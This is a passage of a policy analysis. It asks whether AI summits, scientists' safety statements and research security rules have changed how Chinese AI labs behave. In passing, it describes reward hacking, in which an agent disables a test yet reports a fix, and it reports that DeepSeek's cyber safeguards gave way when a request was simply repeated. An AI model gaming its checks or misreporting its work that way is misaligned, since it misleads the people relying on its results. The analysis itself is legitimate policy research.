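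The summit hosts also chose whom to ask, so this pattern does not show that Beijing rejects testing. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names leaders from the same ten countries and the EU that backed the testing statement at Bletchley. Most of them also founded the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, again without China. So the UK and its allies included China in the larger meeting but did most of the practical work on testing in a smaller group.

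### The frameworks that Chinese companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Outsiders could check whether the companies kept their promise, because each undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

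A framework had to explain how the company would assess its models and at what point it would consider a risk intolerable. In the most extreme case, where a company could not keep a risk below that point, it promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all", as MLex (2025) summarises it. Because it included the word "develop", the promise covered training as well as release. On paper, this was the summits' most direct route to the fourth step of the test.

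The UK added more companies to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex noted a significant increase in Chinese companies, including MiniMax. The Beijing start-up 01.AI also joined after Seoul. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign.

None of the three Chinese signatories met the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, includes Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies that had agreed to the commitments but not published a framework. The list is undated, but it includes the final version of xAI's framework, published in August 2025, so any framework from the three would have been at least six months late.

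They were not the only ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, of which 12 had published a framework. France's Mistral, the American company Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute were also missing. But if the eight companies without a framework had been spread at random among the 20, the chance that all three Chinese signatories would be among them is only about 5 percent:

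(8 ÷ 20) × (7 ÷ 19) × (6 ÷ 18) ≈ 0.05

MiniMax and 01.AI joined late, but so did Magic and Nvidia, which both published a safety framework. Zhipu had nearly nine months to prepare one. In January 2025, a few weeks before Zhipu's framework was due, the United States put the company on its export blacklist, which probably didn't make it more willing to cooperate with a Western safety scheme. No government had said it would penalize companies that missed the deadline, and none did.

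Publishing a framework would have been only a first step. The Future of Life Institute (2025) treated publishing a framework and substantially implementing it as separate stages in its survey of companies. Zhipu or MiniMax may well test for severe risks without a published framework, but outsiders then have no stated limit to judge their decisions against.

### China's absence from the Paris Call

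On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. The UK, Japan and Sierra Leone had also signed by the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Neither list includes the Chinese government or a Chinese company.

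The declaration's signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down, including during training. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

In one clause, developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open weights. Safeguards are much easier to remove from downloaded weights than through an API, and Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open-weight models. But the clause doesn't cover the developers whose choices about open weights matter most. Hugging Face, which distributes many of their models, did sign and could act on altered copies on its own site.

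China did not sign the declaration, but this may mean little, because it is unclear whether Macron asked it to. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The declaration is still open to new signatories.

### Did the invitation open channels that others used?

Supporters of the invitation can point to September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). That is closer to practical cooperation than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. On this view, officials had to get used to discussing AI safety with each other before they could agree on such a channel, and they began doing so at Bletchley.

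The timing is consistent with this, since Joe Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI two weeks after Bletchley, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. But the two governments were already preparing the Biden–Xi meeting when Wu travelled to Britain. The 2026 agreement came almost three years after Bletchley, under a different American president.

The American and Chinese governments' accounts of their AI dialogue do not mention the summits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' wording on AI, which is nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology. Xinhua credits Xi's state visit to Washington for the dialogue. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), the two sides also agreed there to improve military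 crisis communications and extend a trade truce. The AI dialogue looks like one part of that wider bargain.

Recent accidents are another possible explanation. In the week before the visit, AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) described how AI incidents had drawn Beijing's attention. Two governments that are frightened by the same events and already meet regularly don't need Britain to bring them together. Bletchley may have made the conversation slightly easier, but there is little evidence that it did.

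There is better evidence that the invitation brought China into a scientific project. At Bletchley, every country present agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (UK government, *“State of the Science” Report*, 2023), and Sunak said each had committed to nominate experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the work, which became the International AI Safety Report. China nominated a member of the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. This gave China a part in an agreed summary of the evidence, which seems unlikely to have happened if the UK had kept it away. However, the report makes no policy recommendations, and no developer has to act on its findings.

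The Seoul commitments may also have influenced Chinese industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's domestic AI Safety Commitments closely resembled them. Both include promises to test models for severe threats, disclose the models' abilities and limits, and set up teams responsible for security. The Chinese version came after Seoul, so borrowing is plausible. But the Seoul text was public, and a Chinese industry body could have copied it even if Zhipu had not signed.

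Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations. In September 2026 it called for a UN-led global framework (Free Press Journal, *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework*, 2026), and Wu had already pressed at Bletchley for developing countries to have more say (Xinhua, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*). China would have more allies in a UN process than at a summit where the host chooses the guests, and a UN process would make it harder for a group like the one at Bletchley to settle the testing rules separately.

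Sunak told the summit that two groups of critics had been wrong: those who said he should not invite China, and those who said he would never get an agreement with it. China signed, so the second group was wrong. His defence against the first group is more modest. The invitation brought Britain some political criticism and a little awkwardness with allies, but it gave China no model access or technology that it didn't already have. Because the drawbacks were so small, China's part in the scientific report may be enough to justify the invitation, even though the companies' promises had produced nothing by their deadline.

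## Do scientists' safety statements change what Chinese labs do?

Scientists from China and the West have held their own meetings on AI safety since 2023. In joint statements, they have asked for far more than China agreed to at the summits, including bans on some kinds of AI system. Like the summit agreements, these statements carry no penalties, so the scientists can succeed only by persuading someone with power over a developer, such as its founder or a Chinese regulator.

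### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The main series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), started the day before the Bletchley Park summit. Its founders were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

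| Meeting | Signatories based in China include | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Zhang Hongjiang (Beijing Academy of AI) | Coordinate safety research and governance across countries |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Xue Lan (Tsinghua), Fu Ying (former vice foreign minister), Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) | Prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves unaided, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
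| Venice, September 2024 | Tang Jie (Zhipu), Lu Chaochao (Shanghai AI Laboratory), Yang Yaodong (Peking University) | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on checking such proof |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Wei Kai (a state-backed institute, CAICT), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | Required safety tests before and after release, red lines that an international body can verify, systems that are safe by design |
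| London, April 2026 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Testing and delayed release for models with dangerous cyber abilities, filtered training data for open-weight models |

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed all five statements, whose demands became more specific over time. In Beijing the signatories said no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted by Silicon UK. A developer could agree to that without knowing how to test for it. In Venice they added that developers should have to show their own governments that a system will not cross such lines. They also suggested "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards", according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Middle powers could set such a condition, although MiniMax's accounts show how little revenue most of them could withhold.

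The London statement comes closest to instructions a company could follow. Its signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They thought delay mattered most for open weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. They also wanted a legal compact "rather than voluntary commitments alone". The statement appears in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

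### Who signed

The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include 25 people based in China who signed at least one of the first four statements. Most are academics or work for state-backed institutes. Only three worked for one of the six main developers: Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng; its chief scientist, Tang Jie, who is also a Tsinghua professor; and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. Each signed once, in 2024. Another signatory, Zhu Yibo, co-founded StepFun, a Chinese developer outside those six. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or MiniMax is on the lists.

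The lists therefore include few people who decide how to train and release a model, and far more who talk to the Chinese government. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying spent her career in diplomacy. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore's government organised a meeting where more than 100 people from 11 countries came to agree on which safety research mattered most. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, drafted the resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). They based it on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google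 DeepMind. All participants then received the draft, and the committee revised it over several rounds of comments.

The document groups research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack.
- **Development** covers specifying how a system should behave, building it to do so and checking the result.
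- **Control** means monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

The document leaves out policy, so it contains no requests to developers. It argues for cooperation on the grounds that competitors can share some safety work with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information. For example, a method for testing whether a model deceives its users could help both DeepSeek and OpenAI without showing either how the other trains its models.

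Fifteen contributors to the 2025 document listed Chinese affiliations, and none worked for a frontier developer. They came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The American side included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

That imbalance had narrowed by the second meeting, in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the payments company Ant Group. All took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers. The new edition adds a fourth area, preparing society for AI failures and misuse, and gives much more attention to open-weight models. It recommends testing what a criminal could do with such a model by retraining it for harmful uses before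 release.

As host, Singapore brought together people who otherwise had few places to meet. The international network of AI safety institutes had started without China, but staff from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes attended in Singapore alongside Chinese researchers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority helped coordinate the writing of both editions of the consensus. Its officials call the consensus "a living document" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and the second edition supports that description. Singapore is well placed for this role because it has no frontier developer of its own and has working relations with both Washington and Beijing, though research security rules may limit how much of the agenda Chinese and Western scientists can pursue together.

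### How a signature could reach a laboratory

Safety statements can most directly change what labs do through the signatories' own organisations. This may have happened at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute where several signatories are researchers. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework that looks a lot like a working version of the Beijing red lines. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. Each area has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, at which a developer should suspend development or release. Researchers tested recent leading models against the framework and judged that none had crossed a red line, though some had crossed yellow ones. But the laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba adopt its framework.

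The scientists themselves emphasise influence through advice to government. Ya-Qin Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a "credible source of references" when writing policy. Zhang helped found the series, so he isn't a neutral judge. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, gives some signatories a formal channel for this advice. Its leaders include Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment describes CnAISDA as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, but finds its exact relationship with the government unclear.

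Industry codes offer a third route. Wei Kai and his colleague Hu Naying, who both signed the Shanghai statement, chair groups in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the association behind China's domestic AI Safety Commitments. But those commitments, which cover testing and disclosure, date from December 2024, seven months before the two signed. The statement therefore cannot have caused the commitments, and both may have come from the same circle of people.

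Work on technical standards and policy proposals can also bring signatories into contact with companies. Yang Yaodong, who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, was in the writing group for the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* with two MiniMax employees. China's main AI standards body has since set up a dedicated safety working group, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

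Hiring is the hardest route to trace. Fortune (2024) calls Yao the mentor of some of China's most successful tech entrepreneurs, and Zhipu came out of Tsinghua. A student who becomes interested in safety through Yao or Tang might bring that interest to a developer years later, but no document would show the connection.

### What the developers have done

Zhipu is the best test of the direct route because its chief executive and chief scientist both signed. It then missed the deadline for the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. By December 2025 it was sharing more about how it assesses risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index's reviewers still thought companies' disclosures neglected key kinds of risk.

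In August 2026 Zhipu did something much closer to what the scientists had asked for. It announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the scores:

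| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building working attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

Zhipu also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, an average of about nine per project. Volunteers maintain many such projects, so two weeks is very little time to fix every vulnerability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic went further by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models and setting no date for general access. Zhipu's plan included the delay and the early testing by vetted security partners that the London signatories wanted, but not their legal compact, and Zhipu decided for itself when the model was dangerous enough to delay.

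Moonshot, which had no signatory on the first four lists, has also curbed offensive cyber use of Kimi, according to an October report in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter also covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an AI agent learns to earn a high score in training without doing the task properly.

ByteDance's new AI data and safety department is probably a smaller change than it sounds. It ranks alongside the company's main AI and video divisions, and a former TikTok executive runs it. But TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) traces it to a global data team formed in 2023 and describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. Some of that work could serve safety, for instance if the staff removed instructions for making weapons, but most of it is what any developer needs to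 train a good model.

The table compares five of the scientists' demands with known examples from the six developers. It is not a full record of the developers' safety work, since a company can test a model without publishing anything.

| Demand | Where the scientists made it | Known examples |
|---|---|---|
| Set red lines and stop before crossing them | Beijing, Shanghai | Zhipu and MiniMax promised frameworks in connection with the Seoul commitments; METR listed neither as having published one |
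| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Shanghai, London | Zhipu published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights |
| Delay release or restrict dangerous uses | London | Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights; Moonshot curbed offensive cyber use of Kimi |
| Allow independent checks | Venice | Zhipu used vetted security partners; Chinese, British and American institutes have tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot |
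| Invest in safety research | Ditchley Park, Venice | DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking; ByteDance has a data and safety department |

The clearest gap is in safety frameworks. At least 12 companies worldwide had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

### What outside tests found

In July 2025 CAICT, the state-backed institute where Wei and Hu work, published test results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT and Ant Group also found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which a filter that reads only the final answer would miss.

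The UK's AI Security Institute found that users could get past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards just by asking again, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI.

Concordia AI has the longest comparable series of risk data. Its monitoring platform tracks 15 developers worldwide for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control (*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The Shanghai signatories had warned mainly about deception and loss of control, where progress then stalled. This is only weak evidence against their influence, because the trend also includes American developers.

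The Future of Life Institute's index instead has seven outside reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, with a survey to fill in the gaps. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the 2026 survey, but neither did xAI and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The method rewards openness, so a company that tests carefully but discloses little would score badly.

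The institute's president, Max Tegmark, helped write the first Singapore Consensus, and Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. Both organisations therefore have a stake in the statements and good reason to notice any progress, which makes Concordia AI's discouraging figures more believable.

### Other reasons for the changes

If signing IDAIS statements changed how companies behave, Zhipu and ByteDance should behave differently from the other four developers. Zhipu stands out, but if one of the six had delayed a model for reasons unrelated to IDAIS, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was one of these two. ByteDance has shown little action on the red lines, and Moonshot restricted cyber misuse without having signed them. A chief executive who already worries about AI risk is also more likely to sign a statement and to delay a release, so the two could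 occur together without one causing the other.

#### Chinese regulation

In August 2026, Zhipu had good reason to expect the government to take an interest in its weights. Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published the day before Zhipu's announcement, described an emerging policy. Under this policy, developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models in China. A company expecting such a review might well delay a powerful model voluntarily to show that it can manage its own releases.

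China's existing safety rules match the scientists' demands less closely, because many of the rules concern politics. A substantial part of the internet regulator's tests for AI models covers safety as the Communist Party defines it, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) also describes political requirements in the technical standards for generative AI. Under these rules, a developer can spend heavily on "safety" by training its model to avoid forbidden subjects, and the model may still be just as useful to a hacker.

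Other official measures have been vague or narrow. A new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law provides for better monitoring of risks but creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026 bind companies, but their firmest provisions protect children (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

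#### Customers and American examples

Customer demand probably explains DeepSeek's work on reward hacking. An agent that cheats in training may report that it has fixed a program when it has only disabled the test, and customers don't want to pay for such an agent. Casper and Mindermann make the general point that poor reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents. Work on reward hacking can change how a developer trains its best models, so it comes closer to the fourth step of the test than most of the other examples, but a developer would do this kind of work without any scientist asking.

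Commercial motives fit Zhipu's delay too. Most of its revenue comes from API access and related services, so holding back the weights for two weeks costs it little and may send impatient users to the API. A public ledger of vulnerabilities is good advertising for a model that finds them. (Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max's weights closed avoids the irreversible release that worried the London signatories, but it also lets Alibaba charge for its best model.)

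It is at least as plausible that Zhipu was copying American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it most wants to match, had already restricted their strongest cyber models, and Zhipu could have followed their example without the London statement. The statement might still have made a delay look respectable in China, where Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have more influence than Anthropic does.

### Slow influence through Beijing

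Supporters of the dialogues could say that looking for changes at companies within a year or two misses the point. In China the government can order every developer to act at once, so the sensible strategy is to persuade officials and wait. The sequence of events gives this some support:

1. In March 2024 the scientists presented the Beijing red lines to senior officials, who were enthusiastic by the organisers' account.
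2. In September 2025 version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework added the aim of keeping AI under human control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the official approach, according to China Daily.
3. In July 2026 Xi Jinping referred to the loss of control over AI in a public speech, his first known mention of it (DigiChina's *Forum*).
4. In September 2026 the regulator warned about loss of control and biological risks, and version 3.0 of the framework appeared, according to Concordia AI.

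Officials now use the scientists' vocabulary but may not mean the same thing by it. The DigiChina contributors doubt that Chinese leaders share the safety researchers' worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, seemed to treat human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that much of the academic debate seems to have had limited influence on policy.

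Officials' views may also influence the statements. Fu Ying and the CAICT staff are unlikely to sign a statement that Beijing strongly objects to, so their signatures may show what officials were already willing to hear. That would be useful for foreign governments to know, but it would not mean that the statement caused later policy.

The slow route, through state officials, seems more promising because few signatories run a frontier developer and many advise the state. It also gives middle powers a modest role. Britain, Italy and Singapore hosted the meetings, but Chinese scientists then had to persuade Chinese officials.

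Even if Beijing's plans for open weights include a security review for every frontier model, they will not settle whether the scientists' statements had any effect. Beijing could want such a review to keep valuable technology at home, or to avoid embarrassment when foreign criminals use a Chinese model. Lawfare predicts regulation for the second reason. A requirement to test models for self-replication or deception before release would be better evidence of the scientists' influence, because Beijing has little reason to require those tests for censorship or export control.

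## Do research security rules slow Chinese labs?

Besides chips, Chinese developers need trained researchers and new ideas, some of which come from universities in middle powers. Several governments now limit that supply through research security rules, which restrict funding, visas, partnerships or knowledge transfer to keep sensitive research away from foreign states. These rules can also hinder the joint safety work that Chinese and Western scientists have called for.

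### What each rule blocks

| Rule | What it blocks | Does it single out AI? | Chinese institutions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's grant policy | Federal money for sensitive research if anyone on the project has ties to a listed institution | Yes | Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and many others |
| EU research funding | Grants to Chinese organisations in most technical fields | Yes | All universities under China's industry ministry |
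| UK student and researcher vetting | Study or research in sensitive subjects without clearance | Its stated concern is military technology | None |
| UK investment screening | Company purchases that threaten national security | Yes | None |
| Australia's 2024 law | Giving controlled technology to some foreigners in Australia without a permit | Only if it is on the defence control list | None |
| Dutch screening plan | Access to sensitive research without a background check | Yes | None |

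Canada's policy is the most specific about institutions. Federal funders reject a project that would advance a sensitive technology area if any of its researchers works for, or takes support from, a listed institution. The policy has applied to new funding rounds since May 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. AI and big data is one of the eleven areas on its *Sensitive Technology List*, and the University of Victoria notes that the list used for research grants has the same headings.

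The January 2024 edition of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) includes several strong centres of computing research, including Beihang, Harbin, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. But it leaves out Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities and lists no AI developer. A Canadian professor can therefore spend a federal grant on language-model research with Tsinghua, where Zhipu began, but not with Beihang. The policy doesn't cover projects that only use existing AI tools, according to the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne, Minister Holland and Minister LeBlanc* (2024).

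The EU's limits are broader. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) sets the rules for the EU's main research fund. Chinese organisations cannot join its innovation actions, which turn research into products, and can join its ordinary research projects only in fields such as climate, food and culture. For innovation projects in AI, the Commission can also exclude European companies with Chinese owners. Universities under China's industry ministry, which include Beihang and Harbin, cannot take part in the programme at all. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* lists the limits on ordinary research projects among the changes for 2026. The limits apply to organisations rather than nationalities, so a Chinese citizen at a Dutch university can still work on an EU grant.

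Australia and the UK put more of the burden on individuals. Since March 2025, researchers in Australia have needed a permit to give controlled technology to someone from a country outside an approved list, and they can go to prison for up to ten years if they do so without one. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024) gives the example of a supervisor who hands a foreign PhD student blueprints for a hypersonic vehicle. The supervisor needs no permit if the blueprints are already public. The law also exempts fundamental research that scientists are free to publish, which covers much of what university AI groups do.

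The UK requires students and researchers from most countries, including China, to get clearance before they work on certain sensitive subjects. Its ministers can also block the purchase of a British company on security grounds. They received more notifications in the year to March 2026 but intervened in a smaller share of deals, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). This power could stop a Chinese developer from buying a British AI start-up, but not from offering jobs to the start-up's engineers.

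The Dutch government has been trying to set up a similar screening system. Its 2025 bill covered researchers and master's students in fields including AI and microchips (Security Management, *screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*). Computable reported that ministers expected about 8,000 checks a year. In June 2026 the education minister told parliament that the broad version was not feasible and that officials were studying a narrower one (Dutch government, *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid*, 2026). The agency that would run the checks had already said it could not start before 2028 (Ad Valvas, *Screening of foreign students and researchers still years away*, 2026).

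### What refusals and joint papers show

The UK government publishes the clearest vetting figures. In 2025 its scheme approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343 (4.5 percent), according to *UK strategic export controls 2025* (2026). The refusal rate was 4.0 percent for students and 7.3 percent for researchers. If the Dutch refused people at the same overall rate, 8,000 checks a year would produce about 360 refusals across all nationalities and subjects.

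The British government told a member of parliament that it does not publish decisions by country (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, 2023), so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,343 were Chinese or how many worked on AI. The total also excludes people who did not apply because they expected a refusal.

The rules do not seem to have put Chinese students off Britain in general. A record number applied for undergraduate courses in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese applicants ‘could increase further’ if UK shows stability* (2025). ICEF Monitor found that Chinese applicants became even more likely to get a study visa over the following winter. But these figures cover every subject, and few undergraduates are close to joining a frontier lab.

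Joint papers are a better measure of research ties. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) uses a database of scientific publications to track China's output from 2018 to 2025. The table gives the paper's approximate totals, and the second row is calculated from the other two.

| Papers with authors in China | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in China only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Authors in China and abroad | 140,000 | 230,000 |
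| Total | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |

The number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors rose by almost two-thirds. Their share of all Chinese papers fell from about 23 percent to 18 percent because the number of papers without foreign co-authors grew even faster.

Wagner found that the share fell less in sensitive fields than in others, which is the opposite of what should have happened if security rules were driving the change. Between 2018 and 2022, it fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 points in psychology, and computer science had one of the smallest declines. She argues that scientists keep their most valuable partnerships despite the extra trouble and let weaker ones go.

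She also compared the wording of about 9,000 computer science papers by authors in China with a worldwide sample. Security-related words became rarer in the Chinese papers but more common in the worldwide sample. Some authors may have learned to describe the same work in less alarming terms, which would make it harder for officials to spot.

Wagner's draft is preliminary, and she does not claim to measure the effect of any policy. She puts the growth in China's total output at 54 percent, although her own totals more than double. Her comparison of fields ends before Canada's policy and Australia's law took effect. The draft is better evidence that earlier pressure, much of it American, did not push Chinese computer scientists out of international research.

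*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) looked at AI in particular, using nearly two million papers published between 1990 and 2021. It compared the number of papers each pair of countries wrote together with the number expected if countries with the same overall totals had chosen partners at random. This avoids mistaking China's growing output for closer ties.

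| Direction of AI research ties, 2000 to 2021 | Middle powers |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | UK, Germany |
| Towards both | Canada, Japan, France, Italy, Netherlands |
| Towards China, away from the United States | South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore |

South Korea and Taiwan, which supplied much of Huawei's memory and processors, were moving closer to China in AI research, although Korean prosecutors have pursued engineers accused of leaking memory technology. Britain was already moving away from China before most of the current rules existed, so a later fall in British–Chinese papers would not by itself show that the rules worked.

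### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Even a rule that ended every joint project might not much slow a frontier developer that recruits mostly in China. The best evidence comes from Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart at the Hoover Institution (2026), an American think tank, who traced the careers of everyone credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction from the other rows.

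| DeepSeek authors | Number |
|---|---|
| All authors | 356 |
| With known affiliations | 271 |
| Never affiliated outside China | 145 |
| Affiliated with an American institution at some point | 80 |
| Affiliated abroad, but never in the United States | 46 |

More than half of the people with known affiliations had spent their whole careers in China, as had ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers. Middle powers alone might have controlled the foreign experience of the 46 people in the last row, who make up 17 percent of the known group, though some of them may have been in countries that are not middle powers. Some of the 80 with American ties had probably also worked or studied in a middle power.

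Head counts may understate the value of foreign training. The 80 researchers with American ties were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. They may have become better researchers in the United States, or American universities may have picked people who were already outstanding. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the first version of the study, found that 63 percent of those with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

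Of the DeepSeek researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. This creates a dilemma for host governments, because refusing a student may deprive a Chinese lab of some skills, but making life difficult for a researcher who would have stayed could give the lab a trained employee. Only 13 researchers had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them also returned, so a long stay doesn't guarantee that someone will settle.

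Other Chinese labs may recruit differently from DeepSeek, and affiliations aren't a record of what people learned. Still, a new rule in Canada or the Netherlands would mostly affect people who might join DeepSeek years from now, and the company could fill many of those jobs with graduates of Chinese universities. Its researchers can also read foreign papers and study other companies' open weights, even if none of them has been abroad.

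Chinese companies can also hire foreign researchers without bringing them to China. Huawei has long had research centres in Canada and Britain. Canada's list names research institutions rather than companies, so it does not bar a professor who takes Huawei's money from receiving a federal grant, though separate Canadian guidelines cover partnerships with industry. The EU's limits can keep a Chinese-owned laboratory in Europe out of publicly funded AI projects, but the parent company could pay for the work itself.

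### The security services' case and the universities' case

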